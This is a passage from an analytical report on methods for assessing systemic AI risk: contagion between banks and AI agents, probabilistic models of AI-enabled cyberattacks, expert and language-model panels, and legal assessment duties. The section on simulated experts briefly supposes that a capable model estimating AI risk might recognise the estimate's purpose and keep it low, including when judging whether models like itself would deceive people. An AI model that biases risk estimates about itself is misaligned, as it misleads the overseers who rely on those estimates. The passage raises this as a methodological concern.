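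There is more evidence on warning signals. In *Systemic risk and the macroeconomy* (2016), Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt used several decades of US and European data to test whether each of 19 measures of systemic risk predicted unusually bad outcomes for industrial production and other parts of the economy. Only a few predicted these outcomes well on their own, but indexes that combined the measures had some success with data not used to construct them. Most of the 19 are based on market prices rather than records of who owes whom, so the study tests warning signals, not cascade models. It still suggests caution about any single measure of systemic risk, even in finance, which has far better data than AI.

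### From loans to AI

A network model of AI needs the same ingredients as a model of lending, but what they stand for depends on whether the modeller is interested in outages or errors:

| | Loans between banks | Outage at an AI supplier | Error passed between AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes | Banks | Banks, models, data centres and data suppliers | Agents |
| Links | Debts | Reliance on a service | Messages |
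| Capacity to absorb | Capital | Hours a customer can manage without the service | Chance that an agent rejects the error |
| Failure | Losses reach capital | The outage outlasts the backup | The agent repeats the error as true |

Outages are easier to model. Suppose supplier A's model is down for six hours. Five of its seven customers can screen payments by hand for four hours and the other two for eight, so five banks stop paying after four hours. The modeller can then feed their missing payments into a model of the loans. If both suppliers rent the same data centre, a failure there could stop all ten banks from paying, although a map of only banks and models would show two separate groups.

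Glasserman and Young's limits do not apply to errors that agents copy, because those limits rely on losses being divided among creditors. Creditors who share a debt of €8 million can lose at most €8 million between them, whereas a false statement sent to eight agents reaches each of them in full. Upper's finding that cascades are unlikely does not apply to these errors either, because it reflects how much real banks lend one another relative to their capital.

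The general lessons carry over to AI systems. A bank can depend on a firm it has no contract with, the result can depend on how much each node can absorb, and a model that leaves out people's reactions is a poor guide to a crisis. The last point matters more for AI agents, since their reactions to one another may be the main way failures spread.

Modelers also lack the kind of data for AI that they have for finance. Hacker and colleagues contrast financial markets, which have fairly well-defined capital rules, with AI systems, which are more opaque and have more feedback loops. Supervisors know how much capital each bank holds, but there is no comparable standard measure of how long a bank could operate without its AI model.

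### Maps of the AI supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) made the largest public attempt to chart these links. They started with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for news of partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022. A language model then extracted the relationships from over 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, but fewer separate relationships, because a link reported in several months is counted once for each month.

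The map can show indirect dependence. In one entry, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. In another, IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model. A bank that hired IBM could therefore depend on OpenAI without having a contract with it.

Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries against their sources. They fully confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status, and could not check four. That is good accuracy for the links on the map, but the check does not measure how many links are missing. Private contracts do not appear, the searches were in English, and coverage is best close to the 36 developers. The map would probably not show that seven of the ten banks use supplier A unless somebody had announced it.

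Even a complete map like this would provide only the first two rows of the table above. A modeller who knows that a bank uses a model still doesn't know how many of the bank's payments go through it, how long the bank could do without it, or how quickly the bank could switch to another supplier. The banks' supervisor would have to ask them for this information.

Diagrams can record details that a list of suppliers leaves out. Agentology, the notation in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, has different symbols for people, software that always responds the same way, and software whose response is uncertain. It also distinguishes agents that send each other messages from agents that affect each other through their surroundings, as drivers do through traffic lights. A second type of diagram shows processes in order, with dashed arrows for feedback and separate levels for individual agents and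 the whole system. An analyst could use it to show how held payments make other banks look short of cash, which leads their agents to hold more payments.

However, the notation has no amounts, probabilities or update rules, so nobody can calculate an outcome from a diagram. The banks' loop looks the same whether its gain is 0.5 or 1.08, although the tipping point lies between those values. The study classifies systems with only reinforcing feedback as unstable, but the banks' loop settles at a gain of 0.5.

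### How errors spread among AI agents

The missing rules for how errors spread have to come from experiments. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted false information into groups of agents that answer questions together, testing three language models in six layouts each. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in material that all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. In these tests, shared errors did far more damage than errors that had to spread.

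The effect of the number of links is less clear. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapt a model of infectious disease. In its simplest form, each agent that repeats an error passes it on to an average of

R = q × τ × k

others at first, where k is the number of links per agent, τ is the amount of exposure through each link, and q is the chance that an exposed agent accepts the error. Above 1 the error tends to spread, and below 1 it tends to die out. In simulations with 32 agents, a q of one-third and a τ of 0.12, raising the number of links from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.2. The chance that the error reached at least seven agents rose from 4.6% to 19.6%.

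If each agent instead has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its contacts, adding links weakens the existing ones and k drops out of the formula. Debts work more like this, since a bank that borrows a given sum from more lenders owes each of them less. A modeller who applied a rule for debts to messages would underestimate the danger of adding links.

Removing links can also make agents less accurate, because each one hears from fewer others. If each agent is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, an agent needs to hear from 16 others before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit of extra links is probably smaller.

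Niu and colleagues also tested six Grok 4.3 agents on 36 invented questions, giving one agent a false answer at the start. When each agent had two, four or five links, an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 of that agent's neighbours accepted the answer, always one-third of them. But the researchers had told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were. In all 420 decisions, the agents chose the more reliable one, or answered "unsure" if the two were equal. The one-third share therefore resulted from the reliability levels the researchers chose. The experiment confirms that links add exposure, but it does not measure how easily agents accept false answers.

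On the 12 questions where the error was allowed to spread until it stopped, it reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links, and 33% when each had four or five. With few links, an agent that rejected the error could block its path. With four, the error already reached every agent that would accept it, so a fifth link did not spread it further.

Two older experiments disagree about chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, made one of six GPT-3.5 agents give a wrong answer. On their measure, the error harmed the group's answer up to 19% less in a chain than when every agent heard from every other. Correct answers also spread less well in a chain, and accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links between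 agents.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), by contrast, chains did worst. Faulty agents reduced accuracy by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in groups of equals and 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper attributes the hierarchies' advantage to a senior agent that can compare several versions of the same work. The ability to check work may also explain the disagreement about chains, which are fairly safe if later agents can answer the question themselves but fragile if they have to build on what they receive. An assessor therefore needs to know what the agents do with messages as well as who sends them to whom.

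Passing work from one AI agent to another can reduce errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports 500 experiments with chains of language models. In chains of three, a score for false content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, although each step also slightly lowered the quality of the answers.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents working independently amplify errors by a factor of 17.2. This figure is based on an analysis of the text the agents produced, and it measures extra work, not extra wrong results. The independent agents never communicated, so no error could spread between them. They failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, a ratio of about 1.2. In the three layouts where agents communicated, the ratio of their failure rate to the single agent's was between 0.98 and 1.03.

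### Predicting the spread

A network model is most useful if it can predict what will happen in an untested layout. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked a single false claim through groups of agents in four layouts. They fitted an equation whose two main parameters are the chance β that an agent adopts the claim from a neighbour in one round and the rate δ at which agents drop it. The fit was close, with typical errors of about 3 to 7 percentage points in the share of agents that had adopted the claim.

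But β, fitted separately for each layout, ranged from 0.37 to 0.92. If β described only the agents, it should have stayed about the same. The equation describes past spread well, but a modeller who measured β in one layout could not safely use that value in another.

The network's layout alone is not enough to predict how failures spread either. *ValueFlow* (2026) studied how a change in one agent's values affects a group. A simple formula based on how many other agents that agent can reach and how many it hears from explained only about 12% of the variation in the effect. In star-shaped groups, where everything passes through a central agent, the formula's predictions tended to be in the wrong direction.

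Yu and colleagues had more success by measuring each agent's reactions first. They ran the same task with and without an inserted error and recorded how much each agent's input and output changed. From about 100 pairs of runs, they estimated how strongly each agent passes on different kinds of error, then combined these estimates along the links between agents to predict the effect on the final answer.

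The predicted ranking of the test conditions, from least to most affected, had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predicting the final answer directly from the inserted error gave a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58. The method also identified the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most.

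It was much less accurate about the size of the effect. The average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the direct method's 0.25 to 0.26. Upper reached a similar view of bank lending models.

The ten banks' supervisor could use such measurements to choose between two sets of instructions for the agents, picking the one that leads them to spread less trouble. She would need access to all ten agents and would have to repeat the measurements after every major update. Even then, the method would probably be too imprecise to show which side of the tipping point the banks are on.

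## Probability models of causal pathways

A network model computes how far a failure spreads once it starts. The supervisor also needs to know how likely the failure is to start, and that may depend on a series of events that have never all happened together. Causal probability models split the series into steps, assign each step a probability, and combine the probabilities, much as probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does for a nuclear reactor. Most of this work on AI so far deals with cyberattacks, where analysts have at least some data on what criminals do.

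### From attempts to losses

Suppose criminals try a certain attack 100 times a year. To succeed, they have to break into a bank (a 50% chance), reach its payment system (20%) and get money out before anyone notices (10%). Each success costs $2 million. The expected loss per year is

100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $2 million = $2 million

A new AI model then lets the criminals make twice as many attempts and makes each step half again as likely:

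200 × 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.15 × $2 million = $13.5 million

The loss is now 6.75 times as large, although no single input has more than doubled. An evaluator who tested the model's help with each step separately would have seen three 50% improvements and might have considered each one moderate.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct even if the steps are related, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The 20% must therefore apply to criminals who have already broken in, who are presumably more skilled than average. If an expert thinks of the average criminal instead, both the estimate and the product will be too low.

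### PRA for AI: pathways and bands

Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation of PRA starts from their index of a system's capabilities, knowledge, affordances and impact domains. Assessors trace risk pathways forward from a property of the system to the harms it could cause, and backward from a harm to the conditions that would have to come first. For the ten banks, an assessor who works forward from the agent's authority to hold payments would reach late payments and then the other agents' reactions. An assessor who works backward from customers being unable to pay might also find an outage at supplier A, which is unrelated to that authority.

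For likelihood, the framework includes a formula that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quote in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors choose probability bands that span orders of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", so they do not need precise probabilities. They combine these with severity bands in a ten-level matrix. A report card then lists the level of each risk, with the evidence and assumptions behind it.

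Bands with defined odds are better than words like "unlikely", and they suit a field in which a precise figure would mostly be invented. But the range widens quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If each of the three factors lies between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. That covers three bands, and an assessor who reports only the middle one hides much of the uncertainty that the bands were meant to show. The matrix is also coarse. If both scales rise tenfold per band, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

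### The scenario method: attackers, attempts and damage

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, want estimates in dollars or deaths per year. This requires more detail, and they proceed in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of those that are common, plausible or especially likely to change with AI.
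2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers without AI, using past incidents and an expert's review.
4. For each number that AI could change, choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that calls for similar skills.
5. Ask experts how the number would change for attackers whose AI can do the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
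6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The fifth step, which is unusual, links a model's benchmark score to an estimate of risk. An expert might be told that a certain coding task is the hardest one an AI model can solve, and then estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a particular type of malware. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve. When a new model appears, the analyst looks up its benchmark score and reads the risk off the curve, without consulting the experts again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier version of this procedure.

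This is a practical way to handle data that go out of date, but it assumes that the same score means the same thing for every model. Two models can get the same score by solving different tasks, and a developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks similar to those in the test.

The simulation uses the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws one value for each input from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, records the loss, and repeats this many times. Some companies already estimate their cyber losses in a similar way with a framework called FAIR, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains.

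The resulting spread shows how unsure the experts are about the average loss, but not how much losses vary from year to year. In the example with one expected success per year, 37% of years would have no success and 8% would have three or more, even if every input were correct. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate risks with heavy tails and recommend modelling those separately. This is a considerable gap for systemic risks.

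### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for cyber capabilities in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a meaningful increase in what an attacker can do), and treat a model as either above the threshold or below it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing this binary test with the probability that a risk has become intolerable, calculated in a Bayesian network.

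Analysts first choose the variables (nodes) and the states each can take, then draw arrows from causes to effects. Next, they enter probabilities from tests, incident data and experts. When new evidence arrives, an algorithm updates every other probability in the network.

They illustrate this with phishing, messages that trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password. Their variables include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers target them, and how many they send. Even a network with two variables shows how the calculation works. In an experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on messages from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose that 30% of phishing messages come from such systems. The chance that a recipient clicks is then

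0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 24.6%

The same network can also be used to reason from effect to cause. If someone has clicked, the chance that AI wrote the message is 0.3 × 0.54 / 0.246, or 66%. This is one way to estimate AI's share of a harm when nobody can tell whether AI was involved in an individual case, but it works only if the 30% is right.

Analysts weight an expert's opinion by treating it as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert puts the chance that an AI-written message gets past a spam filter at 30%, and the analyst gives this the weight of ten messages, three of which got through. A test then finds that 24 of 40 real messages got through. The updated estimate is (3 + 24) / (10 + 40), or 54%. With a weight of 200 messages, it would be only 35%. Jackson and colleagues suggest basing the weight on the expert's confidence, which is a little worrying because confident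 experts are not always accurate.

Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, to combine the steps of their scenarios, so the two approaches are closer than they look. They differ mainly in what they are for:

| | PRA for AI | Scenario method | Network for thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Properties of an AI system | A type of attacker, target and attack | A limit that someone wants to enforce |
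| What assessors estimate | Bands of likelihood and severity | Ranges for attempts, steps and damage | The probability of each state, given its causes |
| Result | A report card of risk levels | A range for the expected yearly loss | The probability that the risk is over the limit |
| Worked out so far | A workbook for assessors | Nine types of cyberattack | An illustration for phishing |

The first is best for a company that wants to know where to look. The second is better for choosing between safeguards, because it shows what each would save. A regulator enforcing a limit might prefer the third, but since no network can calculate how much risk is intolerable, the regulator would still have to decide that.

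### When estimates are wrong together

In the example with an expected loss of $2 million, suppose each of the five inputs (the attempts, the three steps and the damage) could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is a factor of 1.5 to the power of √5, or about 2.5. If all five inputs are off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

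| Errors in the five inputs | 95% range for the expected loss | Average of the simulated losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | $0.8 million to $5.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Shared | $0.3 million to $15 million | $3.4 million |

(The calculation treats 1.5 as a 95% range and the errors as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

The average also rises, because an error that makes the loss 7.6 times as large adds much more than the opposite error takes away. A simulation that draws each input independently therefore understates the uncertainty and produces an estimate that is somewhat too low.

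An expert who overestimates AI's ability to break in will probably overestimate its ability at later steps too. Murray and colleagues account for this by drawing all the inputs for each round of the simulation from the same expert, so that one expert's high estimates stay together. This correction is sensible and easy to apply, but it cannot fix an error that the whole panel makes.

The inputs can also be related in reality, whatever the experts think, because more criminals will try an attack that has become easier. Suppose AI is equally likely to have no effect, which leaves the loss at $2 million, or its full effect, which raises the loss to $13.5 million. The expected loss is then $7.75 million. An analyst who averaged the attempts (150) and the success rates (2.19%) separately and then multiplied would get $6.6 million. Murray and colleagues accept that their models leave out this link.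 Adding it would require another estimate, which they doubt the experts could supply.

### Loops, large tables and a static world

Bayesian networks handle common-cause failures well. For example, seven banks might be supplier A's only customers, each with a 1% yearly risk of a fault, and a tenth of that risk might come from a shared fault that stops all seven. If one bank reports a fault, each other bank's chance of having one that year rises from 1% to 11%. After two reports, the chance for each remaining bank is 93%. A supervisor using this very small network would know to call supplier A after the second report.

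A standard Bayesian network still cannot contain the banks' feedback loop, and copying its variables for each point in time increases the number of probabilities needed. Even without loops, that number is a problem because a yes-or-no variable needs a separate probability for every combination of its causes. Three yes-or-no causes have 8 combinations, and ten have 1,024. No expert can sensibly estimate 1,024 probabilities for one variable, and no dataset on AI incidents is large enough to supply them.

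Modellers usually take a shortcut. If each cause j that is present can produce the effect by itself with probability pⱼ, the chance of the effect is

1 − Π(1 − pⱼ)

Two causes with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. With this formula, ten causes require ten probabilities instead of 1,024. Murray and colleagues use it for alternative ways to complete a step, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. The formula normally includes an extra term for routes nobody has thought of, but they set this term to zero for simplicity, so the result again covers only listed hazards.

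The formula is least suitable for the combinations that make AI risks hard to assess. Suppose knowledge of software flaws is harmless without access to a network, and access is harmless without the knowledge. Each alone has zero probability of causing harm, so the formula also gives zero for the two together. An analyst can add a rule for the combination only if she already knows about it.

Finally, most current models describe a fixed moment. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders respond to each other, both within a single attack and from month to month. For example, if the criminals still made 200 attempts but defenders pushed the three probabilities back to their old values, the expected loss would be $4 million instead of $13.5 million. Modellers can add defenders' reactions, which requires more parameters, or keep the model simple and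 revise it often. The workshop's participants mostly thought that modellers should make revisions in response to events, such as the release of a much more capable model, and not only on a fixed schedule. They also doubted that the field has enough people to keep up.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

The fullest test of the scenario method is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss compared with no AI, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. Expected losses rose further with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks used. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and the AI of October 2025 is now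 long out of date.

The two exceptions are instructive. For espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the models implied that attackers would do less damage with AI than without it. One reason was an expectation that current tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, which is at least possible. The other seems to be a side effect of how the simulation turns an estimate into an average. For quantities such as damage, it uses

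average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI the most likely damage is $2 million and the possible range is $0.5 million to $20 million, which gives an average of $4.75 million. If the estimate with AI has the same most likely value but a range of only $1 million to $3 million, the average falls by more than half, to $2 million, even though nobody has said that AI makes attacks less harmful. The narrow ranges came from language models used in place of experts.

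### How well do experts do?

For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, human experts made the estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom took part in a version of the Delphi method called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first answered alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The group then discussed the answers, with experienced forecasters moderating, and everyone answered again.

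Each person made 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI capability. Completing one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the other eight scenarios had no human panel.

The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Experts whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's should normally give wide ranges, and some did, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to the distance from the group. One expert's estimate was a third of the value without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

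None of this shows whether the group was right, but a forecast about biological risks provides a rare check. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems.

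Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The specialists' relevant estimate is therefore now 1.5%, five times their baseline. They were badly wrong about when AI would reach that level, and their estimate of what would follow has not been checked. This supports the scenario method's practice of having experts estimate only what an attacker could do with a given capability, and using a benchmark to determine when AI has reached it.

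### Language models as simulated experts

In a simulated panel, the analyst gives a language model several expert roles, such as a specialist in testing companies' defences, and collects an estimate and reasons from each. This takes hours, compared with months for a panel of human experts.

The best evidence for this comes from *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). They took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores, hid one score at a time, and asked panels of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. The two leading models they tested, both from 2025, missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining scores. Most of the accuracy disappeared when they concealed the names of the AI agents and benchmarks, so the panels were using knowledge about the agents and benchmarks as well as patterns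 in the numbers.

The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. An average error of five percentage points also matters more for a step with a 10% chance of success, where it changes the expected loss by half. And benchmark scores are easier to estimate than the probabilities a risk model needs. They are published, and the panel sees other numbers of the same kind, whereas nobody has published the success rate of attacks with next year's AI.

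Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. The panels agreed with the humans on most quantities and differed most on distant projections and open-ended counts. One persistent gap arose because the instructions didn't specify what the experts should take as given, and clearer wording brought the answers together. Some apparent disagreement between experts may likewise come from interpreting the question differently.

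In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the expected loss would be less than 3% of its correct value. In the full model, the human experts' estimates produced an increase in risk that was in some cases more than ten times the increase from the simulated experts' estimates. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could do harder tasks, even though such an AI could by definition do the easier ones too.

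A more basic objection, which the workshop paper calls circularity, is that language models would be estimating the danger of language models. The estimating models share training data and design with the systems they assess, so they may have the same blind spots. A very capable model might also recognise what the estimate is for and have some reason to keep it low.

For phishing, this worry seems modest, since there is plenty of outside evidence and a human can check the reasons. It is much more serious for loss of control, because the estimator has to judge whether models like itself would deceive people, with hardany outside evidence to check its answer against. The low estimates in the ransomware scenario do not prove such a bias, since cautious human experts gave similar ones. But a biased panel would produce the same numbers as a cautious one, and nobody can yet tell them apart. Using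 another company's model as the estimator would only partly help, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Simulated panels are probably good enough to show which inputs are worth a human expert's time. But the other eight cyber scenarios relied on them more heavily, perhaps too heavily. The panels supplied all the estimates of AI's effect, and one specialist checked for implausible values.

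### Checking models of events that have not happened

An insurer can compare a flood model with a century of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. If one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, the probability of twenty years without one is 82% under the first and 98% under the second. Two decades without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the second model over the first.

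More common events offer better tests. One of the ransomware models predicts that criminal groups will attempt many more attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data once AI can do every task in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. They would have to revise the model if no rise appeared, and if one did, they would still have to show that AI caused it, which is hard when criminals' other tools are changing at the same time as AI.

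For the rest, modellers must rely on partial checks. Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. Modellers can also split a change in risk among its causes. When inputs multiply, each input's share is the logarithm of the factor by which it changed, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the risk changed. In the example, doubling the attempts accounts for ln 2 / ln 6.75, or 36% of the increase, and each of the three steps accounts for 21%. Across the nine cyber scenarios, no single factor was consistently the most important, which is some evidence against safeguards that target only one. A ranking of factors that stays the same when different experts supply the numbers is more trustworthy than the dollar figures. But these checks only test the model against itself, so a model that omits the most important step could pass them all.

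Modellers can validate single components by experiment. If experts say that AI raises a beginner's chance of completing a step from 20% to 30%, an uplift study can test that. Murray and colleagues plan to register such predictions before the results are known, which would keep them from explaining away a wrong prediction. This seems the most promising of the partial checks, since it compares an estimate with something outside the model. It works for steps that volunteers can attempt in a laboratory, but not for estimating how many criminals there are or what a blackout would cost, the quantities on which the experts disagreed most.

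Reviewers can also catch some errors. In one trial, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. The trial involved only one reviewer and a familiar type of attack, so it shows little more than that he read the numbers attentively. For Bayesian networks, Jackson and colleagues suggest a longer list of checks, such as whether the arrows match known stages of an attack and whether important variables are missing. Their hardest check to pass is backtesting, which tests whether the network would have predicted recent AI-run hacking campaigns from the data available beforehand.

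The workshop's participants leaned towards building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Weather forecasters do this routinely, and they give more weight to the models that have predicted best. AI risk models have no such record, so any weights would be a matter of opinion. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they all use the same experts or benchmarks. A comparison is most useful for decisions that need only a ranking. Two models may estimate a bank's yearly loss at $2 million and $20 million, but if both show that extra login checks prevent more of it than staff training does, the bank can use that ranking to choose between the two measures.

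### Mostly misuse and loss of control

These methods work best when someone attempts something that takes a series of steps and the harm can be measured. Murray and colleagues expect their method to extend from cyberattacks to biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control, though they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They make no claim that it applies to bias or labour market disruption. The workshop paper also covers only catastrophic misuse and parts of loss of control, and the method needs changes for loss of control because there is no baseline without AI.

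The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues is broader in principle. It includes indirect harm to society, so an assessor could enter a band for declining trust in the news. But it is hard to say what would count as one occurrence of that decline, or what period its probability should cover. Slow harms also worsen one another, so a single path from cause to harm leaves out much of what happens.

These methods suit some of the ten banks' risks better than others. The scenario method suits a criminal attack on one bank's agent, and a Bayesian network suits a faulty update from supplier A. Both methods are harder to apply to the afternoon when all ten banks stop paying one another, because it has no attacker and no failed step. An analyst would have to decide what counts as an attempt before estimating how many occur in a year.

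## Assessment across firms: legal duties, simulations and stress tests

When all ten banks stop paying one another, the causes lie in two AI suppliers' models, ten sets of instructions and the loans between the banks. Several laws now require companies to assess systemic or catastrophic risks, but each of these laws puts the duty on one company at a time. Four of them stood as follows in December 2026:

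| Law | Who must assess | Which risks | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Systemic risks at EU level | Yes, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Systemic risks from the service and its use | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks from a single incident | Yes, since January 2026 |
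| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Risks from those models | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

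A 2026 package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, did not change these duties but postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses. The legal news site Mondaq lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. So the EU can already fine a supplier that fails to assess its model's systemic risks, but the high-risk rules do not yet apply to a bank that uses a model to decide on loans.

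SB 53 covers a narrower set of risks. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that a catastrophic risk under this law must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If an AI model helps criminals steal $2 million in each of a thousand frauds, the damage totals $2 billion, but probably no single incident comes near the threshold. The definition also excludes the slow erosion of institutions. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, and they choose the method themselves.

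Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, describes similar duties in New York's RAISE Act, which will require disclosures, risk management documents and incident reports. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a draft federal bill under negotiation in September would override state AI laws.

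### The "state of the art"

A provider can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Measure 3.3 of the Code requires providers to carry out risk modelling, which means working out how a systemic risk could lead to harm. They have to build on the risk scenarios they have already developed, take into account the information they have gathered, and use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods".

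The Code names no such method. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as best at the time. If all providers used risk matrices, a slightly better matrix might qualify as state of the art. Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

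The vague wording is defensible, because a code that prescribed a method in 2025 might have locked in a poor one, and researchers have made several new proposals since. But the AI Office now has to judge whether a provider's method is good enough without an agreed standard to compare it with.

Measure 3.4, on estimating the probability and severity of harm, is more specific but allows estimates in simple forms, such as a score of "moderate" or a matrix cell of "unlikely" and "high". A supplier could meet this requirement on form with the kind of matrix that can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, although the method behind the estimate must still be state-of-the-art.

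The Code is stricter about acceptance. A provider must add a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For a new technology, it could start with the multiples that Benjamin and colleagues derived from rockets and the Shuttle. The provider must also define risk tiers by what its model can do. Other measures are optional, so the tiers can leave out how many customers depend on the model.

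The clearest legal duties are the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach to tell the Australian agency. Even a prompt report under these rules would have gone to European or Californian authorities, and neither set of rules requires a developer to tell the Australian government.

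### What platforms have reported

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act is the longest-running example of such a duty. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services. They published their first reports in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed the reports in March 2025 and complained that platforms wrote mostly about user content and much less about their own design choices, such as how they recommend posts. The groups also found little data to show that the platforms' safeguards work.

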